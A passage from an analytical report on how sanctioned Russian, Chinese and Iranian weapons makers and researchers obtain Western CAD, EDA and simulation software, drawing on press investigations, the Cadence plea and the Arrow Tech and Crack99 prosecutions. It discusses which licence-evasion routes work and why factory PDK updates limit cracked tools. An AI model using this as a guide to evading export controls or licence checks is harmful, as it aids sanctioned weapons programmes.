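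Siemens replied that it had supplied no sanctioned goods to Russia and had no direct commercial relationship with Taikan, but acknowledged that some goods might still reach Russia without its knowledge. Fanuc's answer appears in StateWatch's *Chinese Wrapping, Western Filling*, a shorter version of the investigation. Fanuc said it required customers to promise in writing not to supply its control systems to Russia. It declined to discuss its dealings with Neway or Akira Seiki, citing confidentiality.

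Reuters found in August 2025 that a state-owned explosives maker had obtained Siemens equipment through a middleman importing from China, according to UNITED24 Media's *German Siemens Equipment Powers Sanctioned Russian Weapons Plant, Investigation Finds*. UNITED24 Media's *German Engineering for Russia's Army* describes a list of more than 100 deals to supply military plants with machines made by Priminer and fitted with Siemens controllers. The list runs from August 2021 to June 2024 and includes planned shipments, so some deals predate the invasion and others may not have gone ahead.

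UNITED24 Media, which also published the Promoil investigation, has the Ukrainian government's backing, and Ukraine has an interest in tighter sanctions. Reuters doesn't share that interest, and its finding rests on customs and procurement records.

New imports are a small part of the Western machine tools the plants use. Ukraine's military intelligence identified 1,400 such tools at 160 Russian weapons plants and judged that about 80% had probably arrived before the full-scale invasion, according to StateWatch, a Ukrainian think tank. That leaves about 280 newer machines, or fewer than two per plant, although the count includes only machines that intelligence officers found. The older machines resemble software with a perpetual licence, because their owners bought them openly and did not have to deceive anyone to start them.

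### Which routes needed cracking

| Route | What gets the software or machine running | Cracking needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover Siemens licences | A genuine licence that works offline | No, if the licence fits the buyer's computer |
| One licence at several plants | A genuine licence used more than once | Possibly, to pass the hardware check |
| Dassault system sold as a service | A Dutch partner's access, or an altered copy | Unclear |
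| PTC systems already installed | The existing copy, with help from PTC's support | No |
| Machine registered abroad | A genuine key that the maker issues to an intermediary | No, but someone may have to disable a tracker |
| Western controller in a Chinese machine | A legal sale to the Chinese builder | No |

In most of these routes, someone at the vendor or one of its partners approved a request that looked legitimate. Closer checks on resellers, support requests and supposed buyers abroad might have blocked these routes, but better protection inside the program would not have. Leftover licences are the exception, because they need no further approval from the vendor.

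IStories may also have found little cracking because of how it looked for evidence. Resellers can tell a reporter about the software they sell, but an engineer who downloads a cracked CAD program has no reason to call a reseller and makes no payment that would appear in anyone's accounts. The investigation therefore gives little idea of how many arms plants use cracked copies.

Some useful software has no licence check. Renishaw, a British company, makes probes that measure whether a machine has cut a part correctly. *Bypassing Sanctions* (Korotkova, 2024), another IStories investigation, found that anyone could download the basic software without registering. An employee at one Russian defence plant said he used the GoProbe smartphone app, which gives him values to enter into the machine's control panel. An employee at a second plant had both GoProbe and a simplified version of another program,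 Inspection Plus. Renishaw said it had stopped supplying Russia and gave Russian owners of its products no support, but this did not prevent the downloads.

### Evidence from inside named plants

The closest thing to proof that a named plant used Western software also comes from Korotkova. An instrument plant in Ryazan, part of the state arms group Rostec, paid a Moscow company called Algoritm Tochnosti to update its Renishaw software. Unlike the payments to IGA and PTS, this one shows which plant, program and service were involved. But the software is used to measure finished parts, not to design them.

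Documents from Almaz-Antey, the state group that makes Russia's air defence systems, concern another kind of Western software, used to control machine tools. In internal correspondence published by Steblivskyi and Liemienov, companies linked to the group discuss replacement modules for the Siemens Sinumerik 840D controller. Their plants therefore very likely have such controllers, and the plan suggests that the companies no longer trust Siemens to supply spares. A company in the group also makes a Russian control system, and a plant in Ulyanovsk that once belonged to the German-Japanese maker DMG Mori exhibited machines using it in May 2026. But one of Promoil's customers said it had chosen Fanuc because more specialists knew the system and training was easier.

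None of these investigations includes a document showing a Western CAD, simulation or PLM program running inside a named arms plant. An invoice naming the program or a photograph of an engineer's screen would be strong evidence. A leaked design file could be even better, since such files often record which program and version created them.

At least one missile maker seems to be training its engineers on Russian programs. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian weapons manufacturer found to be using German machinery for missile production* (2025) reported that Novator had German lathes but advertised for engineers who knew Russian software such as Kompas, Ascon's CAD program. Novator may also use Western software, because a design bureau that moves new work to Kompas may still need its old program to open and change earlier missile designs.

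## Do chip designers in China and Russia work with pirated tools?

Some small Chinese chip companies probably use pirated tools, though the evidence consists of an unnamed analyst's remarks and a lawsuit. The best-documented case of a banned Chinese organisation using American EDA tools is a military university that bought genuine ones under another name. The evidence on Russian chip designers is too thin to give an answer.

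Piracy might be harder for chip designers than for arms plants, which can cut parts on their own machines. Most chip designers have to send their work to another company's factory, and their tools must match that factory's process design kit (PDK).

### US controls on chip-design software

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Entity List, which names organisations that can receive controlled exports only under a government licence. BIS added Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, in 2019. The restriction depends on who the customer is, so it covers old and new tools alike.

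In August 2022 BIS restricted one kind of tool for Chinese customers in general, software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors (GAAFETs), in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel it flows through. Factories label their processes in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for more advanced chips. Samsung adopted GAAFETs at 3 nm and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for most of the world's designers, at 2 nm, so the rule did not affect most chip design. *Holes In the Chip Design Software Export Controls*, by the AI policy researchers Richardson and Aarne, reports that the three big vendors (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens) publicly asked whether the rule covered a program that can design both GAAFETs and older transistors. It says this ambiguity let vendors keep selling versions without the GAAFET functions.

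In late May 2025 BIS went much further, sending the three vendors letters that required a licence for a broad class of EDA software and technology whenever a party to the deal was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) explains that BIS had normally used such letters against particular organisations, not a whole country. Siemens' *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025) dates its notice to 23 May and confirms that the company restricted access. By 29 May a Chinese chip company could no longer download Cadence's software or Calibre, Siemens' program for checking chip layouts, according to a source there cited in Caixin Global's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025). Synopsys' software was still available. Copies already installed in China kept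 working, according to Kirkland & Ellis, but the letters barred updates, patches and other services.

The ban lasted about six weeks. American and Chinese officials held trade talks in London in early June, according to Caixin Global's *US Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China* (2025). Synopsys (2025) announced on 2 July that BIS had withdrawn its restrictions with immediate effect. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025) reported that Cadence was told the same, and Siemens confirmed its own notice on 3 July.

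The older controls were still in place in June 2026, when the ESD Alliance, the trade body for EDA companies, reviewed them in a webinar with the law firm Covington (ESD Alliance, 2026). Vendors needed a licence to send GAAFET design tools to China or controlled software to anyone on the Entity List. They also needed one for any EDA tool if they knew the customer would use it to design an advanced chip for production in China. Whether a vendor needs a licence therefore often depends on where the chip will be made. Xiaomi, which isn't a banned customer, used American tools to design a 3 nm phone processor that TSMC manufactures in Taiwan.

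BIS also confirmed in December 2024 that a licence key falls under the same controls as the software it unlocks, so a vendor needs the same permission to send the key as to send the program.

The latest change, effective from 19 November 2026, mainly concerns data centres and factories. The summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes no change to the controls on EDA software. The rule does make it harder for factories to treat an advanced chip as uncontrolled when its designer lacks US approval (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

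### The reports of piracy

Around the time of the May 2025 letters, the Financial Times reported that smaller Chinese companies use pirated EDA software from Synopsys and other American vendors. Fudzilla's *Xiaomi and Lenovo hit by US EDA crackdown* (2025) and Tom's Hardware's *U.S. ban on EDA software hits Chinese tech companies hard* repeated the claim. The market-research firm TrendForce repeated it from Tom's Hardware, so all these accounts come from one newspaper article.

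An unnamed semiconductor analyst told the Financial Times that it was "very easy to hack into the system to get the support you need". Tom's Hardware took him to mean running and supporting the software without a licence, but he could also have meant breaking into a vendor's support site to download updates. A vendor could stop such break-ins by securing its servers, but it can't repair a licence check that a user has already altered.

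The analyst also argued that unpaid use partly explains why American vendors' sales in China haven't kept up with the growth of Chinese chipmaking capacity. Sales are a poor guide to piracy, though, because a new factory can fill its production lines with existing designs. Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026) report in *EDA Market Primer* that Synopsys' revenue in China, excluding Ansys, fell by 22% in its 2025 financial year, while Cadence's grew by more than it had forecast. They attribute the fall to export restrictions and Chinese competitors. Synopsys' managers said the companies they couldn't sell to were typically turning to local suppliers.

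Synopsys sued the chip company InnoGrit over licence keys for Synopsys tools, and Richardson and Aarne cite the case as a successful hack. They give it only one sentence and don't explain how InnoGrit got the keys, which programs the keys unlocked, or whether a factory ever made a chip from the resulting designs. If the hack happened as they describe, an EDA licence check can fail like any other check on a customer's machine. A single case is little evidence of how many companies use hacked licences.

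The evidence for outright theft from vendors is even weaker. Lin's *How did Huawei design its Kirin 9000S chip without American EDA tools?* cites a "senior industry expert" who had heard that large EDA companies face thousands of cyberattacks a day and hinted that the attacks came from China. This is hearsay, and most attacks presumably fail.

### Where Huawei got the tools for its 2023 chip

In 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose Kirin 9000S processor was made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, on a 7 nm process. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm, had by then been under Entity List restrictions for four years. Dan Hutcheson, vice chair of the chip-analysis firm TechInsights, said in a webinar that the real question was where the electronic design automation (EDA) tools had come from, and that nobody could tell by looking at the chip.

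Huawei may simply have bought its design tools in time. A former employee of HiSilicon's Belgian subsidiary told Lin's publication, DIGITIMES Asia, that the company bought an enormous number of ten-year licences in 2019, for tools that already supported 7 nm. Those licences would last until about 2029. This is one person's account, and ten years would be unusually long. Richardson and Aarne cite one source who said Huawei's EDA contracts lasted about a year and another who said typical licences lasted three years.

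Richardson and Aarne also heard a rumour that Huawei signed a multi-year contract just before the 2022 controls. This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 listing, after which an American vendor would have needed government permission for the sale.

Eric Chen, an analyst at DIGITIMES Research, suggested that HiSilicon could have adapted its earlier Kirin 9000. This might explain how the company finished so quickly, but HiSilicon would still have needed design tools. TSMC had made the Kirin 9000, so HiSilicon would have had to lay the chip out again within SMIC's manufacturing limits.

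Chinese tools could have done part of the work. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in 2023 that China had basically developed its own EDA tools for processes "above 14nm", which leaves out 7 nm. Empyrean, China's largest EDA company, claimed full support for 7 nm that year, but Richardson and Aarne credit it with a complete set of tools only for 28 nm. Both claims could be right if only some of Empyrean's programs handled 7 nm.

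Industry experts also told Lin that Huawei might have used pirated software, but she reports no evidence for it. Richardson and Aarne consider cracking the least likely explanation, because Huawei sells abroad and a vendor could sue it there. They think Huawei most likely bought tools through shell companies or other intermediaries. They argue that someone can set up a shell company within days, while the authorities may take years to shut it down. They add that BIS has too small a budget to keep watch and that, according to a report by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the databases BIS staff use routinely crash.

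Their direct evidence for intermediaries is limited to Huawei's failed attempt to share licences through a joint project with the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, and speculation about a Synopsys joint venture in China. The licences from 2019 are the better-supported explanation, because a witness from inside the company supports that account. An intermediary could still have supplied whatever the old licences didn't cover.

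### Why a cracked tool may fall out of step with the factory

Chinese writers quoted by Richardson and Aarne argue that cracking advanced EDA tools is pointless because the tools are useless in isolation. Chip factories keep adjusting their processes and issue a new PDK each time. Vendors update their tools to match, so a designer with an old copy runs into trouble when verifying the layout.

According to the same argument, a PDK update also works as a check on the customer's licence. Factories generally support only the latest version, so a designer who couldn't install it would have to submit work based on outdated limits, and the factory would notice.

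Based on claims by four writers, Richardson and Aarne estimate that factories update a process design kit (PDK) about once a month on average, though some do so every few weeks and others about every three months. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that designing a chip at 7 nm or below takes 12 to 24 months. Designers who had to take every update would therefore face 12 to 24 of them in one project, or four to eight if updates came every three months, and each might require a newly cracked tool. The letters of May 2025 were in force for only about 40 days, long enough for roughly one update, so they are little guide to how long an unsupported tool would remain usable.

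Richardson and Aarne estimate that individuals can pirate tools only for processes of about 28 nm and older. TSMC introduced its 28 nm process in 2011. Tools for more advanced processes need more frequent updates, so they take more work to keep cracking. Richardson and Aarne don't apply this limit to companies, and accept that one with Huawei's resources might be able to keep cracking newer tools. Neither the monthly figure nor the 28 nm limit comes from a test with a cracked tool.

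The obstacle also affects only part of a designer's work. Kundojjala and colleagues attribute about 65% of design time, or 8 to 15 months, to verification. Much of this is functional simulation, in which engineers test whether the circuit does what it should. They work from a description of the circuit before anyone lays it out, so a change in the factory's limits should barely affect this stage. Turning the description into a layout takes another 4 to 7 months, and the PDK matters most then. A company could run cracked simulators for most of a project and pay for genuine layout tools only near the end, and the design it sent to the factory would look ordinary.

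### When the factory has no reason to check

Richardson and Aarne limit their argument to factories that care about piracy, and give TSMC as an example. They don't explain how TSMC would learn whether a designer's licence is valid. If the check runs on the designer's computer, it is as open to tampering as any other licence check. The factory has more control through its decisions about who receives the PDK and which designs it will make.

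Factories dictate which tools their customers use. Kundojjala and colleagues report that TSMC, Samsung and Intel all require a layout to pass Calibre before production. But a working cracked copy of Calibre would produce the same result as a paid one. To detect piracy, the factory would have to ask for proof of a licence or get a list of customers from the vendor.

TSMC does examine its customers when it has a legal reason to. After the November 2026 rule, it held back shipments to Chinese and other designers while it reviewed their compliance, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*. That review covered export rules on the chips, not the software used to design them.

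SMIC has much less reason to help American vendors catch piracy, because it is on the Entity List itself and would gain little by reporting a customer's cracked tools. It also can't easily get the latest American tools for its own engineers. If its customers are in the same position, SMIC has an incentive to keep its process design kits compatible with the versions they already have, and a cracked copy could then stay usable for years. This is an inference from SMIC's position, not its known practice.

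The argument about updates is therefore strongest for a small company that wants TSMC to make an advanced chip, and much weaker for a state-backed user that manufactures at SMIC. It is also compatible with the Financial Times' claim, because a small company designing at 28 nm or older is within the range where Richardson and Aarne think piracy is feasible.

### Cadence's sales to a military university

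A criminal case supports Richardson and Aarne's view that buying software under another name is easier than cracking it. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break export controls (U.S. Department of Justice, *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*). Its customer was the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which answers to China's Central Military Commission. BIS had put NUDT on the Entity List in February 2015 because it used American components in supercomputers that the US government linked to nuclear weapons work.

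Cadence's Chinese subsidiary continued to supply the university under the customer name "Central South CAD Center", or CSCC. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* lists 56 transactions between 2015 and 2020, worth about $45.3 million. The Justice Department counts at least 59 exports. Cadence admitted the conduct in both settlements, so this case is better established than anything known about Huawei's tools.

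| What Cadence supplied to CSCC | Transactions | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, sold | 10 | $22.0 million |
| Software, sold | 17 | $2.6 million |
| Ready-made chip designs, licensed for reuse | 7 | $10.8 million |
| Hardware and related software, on loan | 22 | $9.9 million |

Software sales made up only about 6% of the value. Most of the rest was hardware, apparently including emulators, the large machines on which engineers test a chip design before a factory makes it. Hardware can't be downloaded, so piracy could not have replaced most of what the university obtained.

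Several people at Cadence could have recognised that CSCC was an alias. CSCC's listed address, 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, doesn't exist, but 54 Deya Road is on the NUDT campus. Cadence's letters inviting CSCC staff to training courses named the university. A few months after the listing, the head of sales in China told colleagues to write "CSCC" in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Technicians installed machines on the campus, and one described it as a military site with no internet access. A licence check that had to contact the vendor could not have worked there, but Cadence was issuing the licences itself.

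The Justice Department stresses that staff in China hid the customer's identity from Cadence's export-compliance team. According to the BIS order, however, the vice president for the Asia-Pacific region told a senior colleague in 2017 that CSCC was the design arm of the makers of the TianHe, one of the university's supercomputers. A credit manager remarked in 2020 that there was "literally nothing" about CSCC in English. Cadence asked the customer for a written assurance in January 2019, but its lawyers did not stop the sales until September 2020.

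Cadence then transferred CSCC's software and chip designs to Phytium, a Chinese chip company that one employee called "the same customer". Cadence stopped dealing with Phytium in March 2021, and BIS added Phytium to the Entity List the following month. After the two agencies credited each other's fines, Cadence paid more than $140 million, about three times the value of the exports. Cadence said it had significantly strengthened its compliance programme since the events, in a statement quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Cadence Pleads Guilty, Fined for Illegal Chip Design Tech Exports to China*.

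The case does not show how many other aliases exist. Investigators could uncover this one because Cadence's records repeatedly linked CSCC to the university. A shell company with its own staff and a real address would have left far fewer traces.

### Downloads without keys

The BIS order also covers Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron, which Cadence had cut off under their own names. Because of what BIS calls "system-level gaps", all three could still download Cadence software after they were added to the Entity List. The downloads took place between September 2016 and December 2021. Cadence did not send them the licence keys for most of what they downloaded.

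The university's staff also downloaded software from Cadence's portals, but they did so as CSCC, a paying customer. The refusal to issue keys therefore hindered banned users only when Cadence recognised them as banned, and it treated the university as a different customer.

BIS doesn't name the programs or say what the three companies did with the files. It says the companies lacked keys for "the majority" of the software. Some of the rest may have needed no key or worked with old ones, or Cadence may have sent keys by mistake. Cracking a program requires a full copy, which these downloads would have provided. But an engineer who downloaded an update out of habit, or before learning that the account was closed, would have left the same record.

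### Russian chip designers

The downloads also give some evidence about Russia, though the period they cover ends two months before the invasion of Ukraine. They began on about 8 September 2016. The US added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, so the earliest downloads must have been by Mikron, a Russian chipmaker. Mikron was therefore still downloading American EDA software after the US had barred it from receiving any without a licence. BIS doesn't record when Mikron stopped.

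There is little evidence about the years since. Neither the Russian piracy estimates nor IStories' investigation of arms plants' suppliers covers EDA tools separately. The Cadence documents don't mention MCST or Baikal Electronics, which design the Elbrus and Baikal processors, so they are not evidence that either company uses cracked tools, relies on old licences or buys through third countries.

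The reasoning about factories suggests that piracy in Russia would be practical mainly for simpler chips made at home. A designer who wants an advanced chip needs a foreign factory that will accept a Russian customer, and finding one is probably harder than getting the software. A simpler chip might be made at a Russian factory such as Mikron, which has been under American restrictions for a decade and has little reason to ask about a customer's licences. If the process is 28 nm or older, Richardson and Aarne's estimate would put cracked tools within reach even of individuals.

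## How have military researchers in Iran and China obtained simulation software they may not buy?

As far as court records and press investigations show, military researchers in Iran and China have obtained this software mostly from private suppliers. An Iranian businessman allegedly sold military customers American projectile-design software that his hackers had copied by breaking into the maker's network. In China, missile researchers bought American programs through resellers, and a dealer in Chengdu sold cracked copies worldwide. There is no evidence in these cases that a government laboratory cracked the software itself.

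Simulation software is easier to use without the vendor than chip-design tools are. An engineer who calculates the flight of a shell can check the answer on a firing range and doesn't need a foreign factory to accept a design file, so an old copy can stay useful for years.

### The theft from Arrow Tech

Arrow Tech Associates is a small company in Vermont. Its main product, PRODAS, helps engineers design projectiles, from bullets to GPS-guided artillery shells, and calculate how they fly. The US government classes the program as a "defense article", so nobody may export it without a licence from the State Department.

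The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2016), unsealed in July 2017, gives the fullest account of the theft. It charges two Iranians, Mohammed Saeed Ajily and Mohammed Reza Rezakhah. Its claims are allegations that no court has tested.

Prosecutors describe Ajily as a businessman who took orders and passed them to hackers. In August 2007 he allegedly asked Rezakhah to crack a program for an Iranian customer. On 31 July 2012 he allegedly asked Rezakhah to obtain software from a Western company that specialises in aerospace control and simulation. In *Experts*, an Associated Press report, Ring (2017) wrote that the group stole this software, but prosecutors alleged only that Ajily asked for it. They also didn't describe a specific order for PRODAS.

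Rezakhah ran a business called Dongle Labs with a third Iranian, Nima Golestaneh. A dongle is a small device that a customer plugs into a computer to unlock a program. Dongle Labs allegedly sold customers ways to bypass such protections on various programs. Prosecutors don't describe it as the seller of PRODAS.

The break-in took place on 22 October 2012. Golestaneh had been acquiring servers since April, including one in Canada and one in the Netherlands, to make the attack harder to trace. Rezakhah allegedly used both servers and a third computer abroad to send commands to Arrow Tech's website, and got into at least one machine in Vermont. Charles Hillman, Arrow Tech's president, told the Associated Press that the company could track the hackers' every keystroke and that he was impressed by how much they had done in a few hours. The keystroke record helped the FBI trace them but didn't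 stop the theft.

Rezakhah allegedly sent PRODAS version 3.6.5, which was about four months old, and other proprietary information from the machine in Vermont to the Dutch server.

Ajily offered "a version" of PRODAS for sale on 4 January 2012, more than nine months before the break-in. He may have had an older copy, in which case the hackers were stealing a newer one. Or he may have been advertising a program he planned to steal once somebody paid for it. The first explanation would fit the fact that cracked software goes out of date.

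### Did anyone unlock the stolen copy?

Prosecutors don't allege that anyone cracked version 3.6.5. They describe Rezakhah as a cracker and say the group's business included cracking, but they list no acts between the copy's transfer to the Netherlands and an offer of sale the following April.

Ring reported that Hillman doubted the hackers could have unlocked the program without its dongle. Hillman knows how the protection works, but he was reassuring some of his 600 licensed customers at the time, so he had a reason to sound confident. Rezakhah also allegedly earned his living by bypassing such dongles.

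Whether a stolen copy of PRODAS could be made to work without its dongle depends on what the dongle did. If the program only checked that the right dongle was present, a cracker could bypass that check like any other local licence check. If the dongle held something the program needed for its calculations, a copy stolen without it would be incomplete. The indictment mentions only "a code to allow access", which sounds more like a simple check but doesn't settle the question.

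Customers ordinarily downloaded a locked copy of PRODAS from Arrow Tech's website and received the dongle separately. Prosecutors don't say whether non-customers could download the locked copy too. If they could, the hackers didn't need to break in to get it, and may have been looking for an unlocked copy or for information about the lock. The "other proprietary information" might have included either, but nobody has said publicly what it was.

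### Who bought from Ajily

Ajily allegedly sold software through several companies, including Andisheh Vesal Middle East Company. He told Iranian buyers that he could supply PRODAS without the necessary American licences, and on 8 April 2013 he offered it again with similar marketing material. Arrow Tech usually charged between $40,000 and $800,000 for PRODAS, depending on customisation and support. Ajily's price is unknown.

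The indictment names five organisations that Ajily's group served:

- Malek Ashtar Defense University
- Tehran University
- Sharif Technical University
- Khvajeh Nasir University
- Shiraz Electro Optic Industry

Malek Ashtar is a research institute under Iran's defence ministry, according to *Mohammed Saeed Ajily* (2017), a profile on Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes. The institute is the most clearly military customer on the list.

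The names appear in a paragraph about how Ajily advertised his hackers. A dealer has good reason to claim impressive customers, so the list is weaker evidence than invoices would be. Prosecutors also allege that several government and military bodies gave him certificates of appreciation, which would be hard to explain if he had supplied nothing. But the prosecutors don't connect any customer to a particular program. Iran Watch's *Ajily Software Procurement Group* (2017) goes further, alleging that the group sold the stolen software to all five. So there is a good case that Iranian military researchers bought pirated engineering software from Ajily, and a much weaker one that any of them ran PRODAS.

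### What a court has settled

Golestaneh is the only one of the three who has appeared in an American court. Turkish authorities arrested him in November 2013, and he arrived in the United States in February 2015. He pleaded guilty that December to wire fraud and unauthorised access to computers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Pleads Guilty to Facilitating Computer Hacking of Vermont Company*, he admitted that he conspired to hack Arrow Tech and that his role was to acquire the servers. The plea agreement records that a co-conspirator stole the software.

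A month later Obama (2016), in *Executive Grant of Clemency*, gave him a full pardon for all six counts in his 2013 indictment, which covered wire fraud, conspiracy and unauthorised access. The pardon was part of a prisoner exchange with Iran that also freed Jason Rezaian, a Washington Post reporter. The export charges were part of the later case against Ajily and Rezakhah.

| Step | Basis | Has a court settled it? |
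|---|---|---|
| Order | Alleged requests from Ajily to Rezakhah | No |
| Intrusion | Arrow Tech's records and Golestaneh's plea | Partly, through the plea |
| Copy | The indictment and Golestaneh's plea | Partly, through the plea |
| Cracking | The group's alleged business, but no specific claim about the stolen copy | No |
| Resale | Ajily's alleged advertisements and certificates | No |

The other two are unlikely to be tried while they stay in Iran, where the FBI believed they were in 2017. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Iranian Nationals Charged in Hacking of Vermont Software Company* includes the standard reminder that the charges are "merely accusations". OpenSanctions, a database of people under sanctions, lists both men as wanted.

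In July 2017, before any trial, the US Treasury froze any American assets of Ajily, Rezakhah, Andisheh Vesal and the "Ajily Software Procurement Group", which it labelled a transnational criminal organisation (OFAC, 2017). In the same notice it sanctioned another Iranian company, Rayan Roshd Afzar, for supporting the Revolutionary Guards, under a different order aimed at weapons proliferation. The Treasury thus treated Ajily's group as criminals who sold to the state rather than as part of it.

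Three sanctions lawyers, Pelak, Prince and Paner, objected to this label in *National emergency creep threatens OFAC's good standing*. They pointed out that the order's examples were violent syndicates such as the Yakuza and the Mexican cartel Los Zetas, and that nobody had accused Ajily's group of violence or extortion. They thought other orders, including the one on weapons proliferation, would have justified the sanctions. Their complaint is about the choice of legal power and gives no reason to doubt the theft.

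### Cracked software in Iranian weapons work

Evidence for ordinary use of cracked simulation software in Iran is poor, and the more recent cases provide no better evidence than Ajily's. One prosecution does confirm that Tehran has had a private market in cracked professional software. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, an Iranian named Salehvaziri pleaded guilty after the FBI arranged to buy a cracked copy of Prinergy Evo, Kodak's printing software, from him for $1,500. Legitimate copies cost between about $10,000 and $300,000, so he was charging between 0.5% and 15% of the normal price. But this was software for print shops, and he may not have supplied any laboratory.

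Three cases involve the Iranian state more directly:

- In 2020 prosecutors charged Iranian hackers over intrusions into American aerospace and satellite companies. The U.S. Department of Justice said the Revolutionary Guards were looking for commercial information and intellectual property.
- In May 2026 the U.S. Treasury Department sanctioned Ali Majd Sepehr, whose company Sorena allegedly posed as small American businesses to buy restricted goods. These included network-security and encryption products for bodies under the defence ministry, Hayek (2026) reported.
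- In August 2026 prosecutors added eight defendants to a case against the Mabna Institute, a Tehran firm that allegedly hacked for the Revolutionary Guards and others. It stole 31.5 terabytes of academic data, according to Defense One's *DOJ charges 17 Iranians in cybertheft campaign* (2026).

All three concern allegations, and none is about simulation software. They make it plausible that a missile or drone laboratory could get a program by theft or under a false name, but they don't show whether such laboratories use cracked copies. Iran's seventh place in Revenera's piracy ranking doesn't show that either.

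A paper by a weapons researcher that named the program and its version would be stronger evidence of use, but it wouldn't show whether the researcher had a cracked copy, an old licence or one that a colleague abroad had bought.

### Crack99

The prosecution of Xiang Li is better evidence of how cracked engineering software reaches its users, because he was convicted and investigators had bought software from him. Li lived in Chengdu and ran a website called Crack99, which advertised thousands of programs at a fraction of their retail price. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Citizen Sentenced To 12 Years In Prison For Cyber-Theft And Piracy* (2013), he made more than 700 transactions between April 2008 and June 2011, with over 400 customers in at least 28 American states and more than 60 other countries. The programs came from about 200 American companies and included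 tools for aerospace simulation and explosion modelling.

Prosecutors valued the software at over $100 million, or roughly $140,000 per transaction. Firstpost's *Chinese man gets 12 years in U.S. prison for selling stolen software* (2013) describes this as the retail value. Li earned far less, and many of his customers would never have paid full price, so the figure is a poor measure of the vendors' losses.

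Li sold programs that other people had cracked. When a customer asked who had done it, he wrote "Experts crack, Chinese people". Investigators found that Chinese and Russian crackers worked in loose "Fan Groups", which disabled the protection and posted the results on forums and other sites. Middlemen such as Li collected the files, advertised them and guided buyers through installation. Prosecutors said that complex industrial software, once cracked, often didn't work without this help. The claim is believable, since simulation packages can be hard to install even with the vendor's support, though prosecutors had an interest in making Li's part look important.

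Some of Li's customers were in embargoed countries in the Middle East, and some worked for foreign governments. The Justice Department doesn't name these countries or mention any Chinese military customers, so the case doesn't show whether Chinese military researchers used the same forums.

The weapons work that investigators documented was American. Wronald Best, chief scientist of a military contractor in Kentucky, bought ten cracked programs from Li, worth more than $600,000 at retail. He used cracked software to design components for Patriot missiles and for the radar of the president's helicopter. According to ICE's *Chief scientist of government contractor sentenced for conspiring to obtain pirated software*, Best obtained over $2.3 million of pirated software in all, from Chinese and Russian sources, and was sentenced to a year in prison. About a quarter of that software, by value,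 came from Li.

Another customer, Cosburn Wedderburn, was an electronics engineer at NASA. He bought twelve programs worth over $1.2 million, loaded them onto a NASA network and used them on a private contract to do thermal simulation for Huawei. Huawei was not yet on the Entity List, and the Justice Department doesn't claim that it knew about the cracked software. But the arrangement shows that a company can also get round a licence by paying somebody else to run the simulation and send back the results.

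Best's case shows that an engineer in an arms company can do real design work with cracked software. He could have bought the programs legally, so sanctions weren't the reason he used cracked copies. Users in Iran and China who can't buy the programs have a stronger motive, and may be more patient with a copy that is difficult to install.

The case ended on the Pacific island of Saipan in June 2011. Undercover agents had been buying from Li since January 2010 and persuaded him to deliver pirated software there in person. He also brought 20 gigabytes of internal data from an American defence contractor, so he was selling stolen company files as well as cracks from public forums.

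### Harbin and the missile laboratories

The controls have also cut off paying users in China. In June 2020 the United States added two universities with close ties to defence research, Harbin Institute of Technology and Harbin Engineering University, to its Entity List. Chinese media reported that month that staff and students had lost their licences for MATLAB, an American program that engineers use for calculation and for simulating control systems. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, could withdraw the licences because a campus licence depends on the vendor's continued approval.

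The users could then have moved to free alternatives such as GNU Octave, which runs much of the code written for MATLAB, rewritten their work in Python, waited for Chinese replacements, or found a cracked copy. There is no reliable count of how many did each. Widespread piracy would be unsurprising, because popular programs like MATLAB attract crackers, but for Harbin this is only a guess from the circumstances.

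In October 2022 the Washington Post reported that Chinese military groups working on missiles and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, had bought American technology through private Chinese companies. The purchases included specialised aeronautical engineering software, and many of the buyers were under export restrictions. The reporters found hundreds of sales since 2019 in contract documents and interviewed Chinese scientists.

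These contract notices deserve more trust than the promises Russian resellers made to IStories, because laboratories write them to get goods delivered. A notice can prove that a laboratory ordered an American program from a reseller, but not that the reseller delivered a genuine licence. Some resellers may have supplied cracked copies, though many copies were probably genuine, because a reseller in China could buy most simulation software legally as long as it concealed the real customer.

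### Private crackers, resellers and state bodies

| Case | Who got the software | What the user had to do | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajily's customers in Iran | Private hackers and crackers | Place an order | Theft partly admitted; sales never tried |
| Crack99 | Unnamed crackers, then a middleman | Pay and follow instructions | Conviction |
| Chinese missile laboratories | Resellers | Order through a local company | Contract documents and interviews |
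| Harbin universities | Unknown after the cutoff | Unknown | Press reports of the cutoff only |

In these cases, the state was a customer. Even the National University of Defense Technology, which used an alias to get Cadence tools, bought them from Cadence's own sales staff. The Iranian government allegedly employed hackers for other purposes, and they could have broken into a software company. But it may have had no reason to use them for this if a businessman in Tehran was already offering the software.

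Brian Wallace of the security company Cylance told Ring that governments provide much of the income of groups like Ajily's, though they neither create nor own them. Phil Sussman, who ran a cybersecurity institute at a military college in Vermont, said such services had been for sale for five or six years on the dark web, the part of the internet that hides its users' identities.

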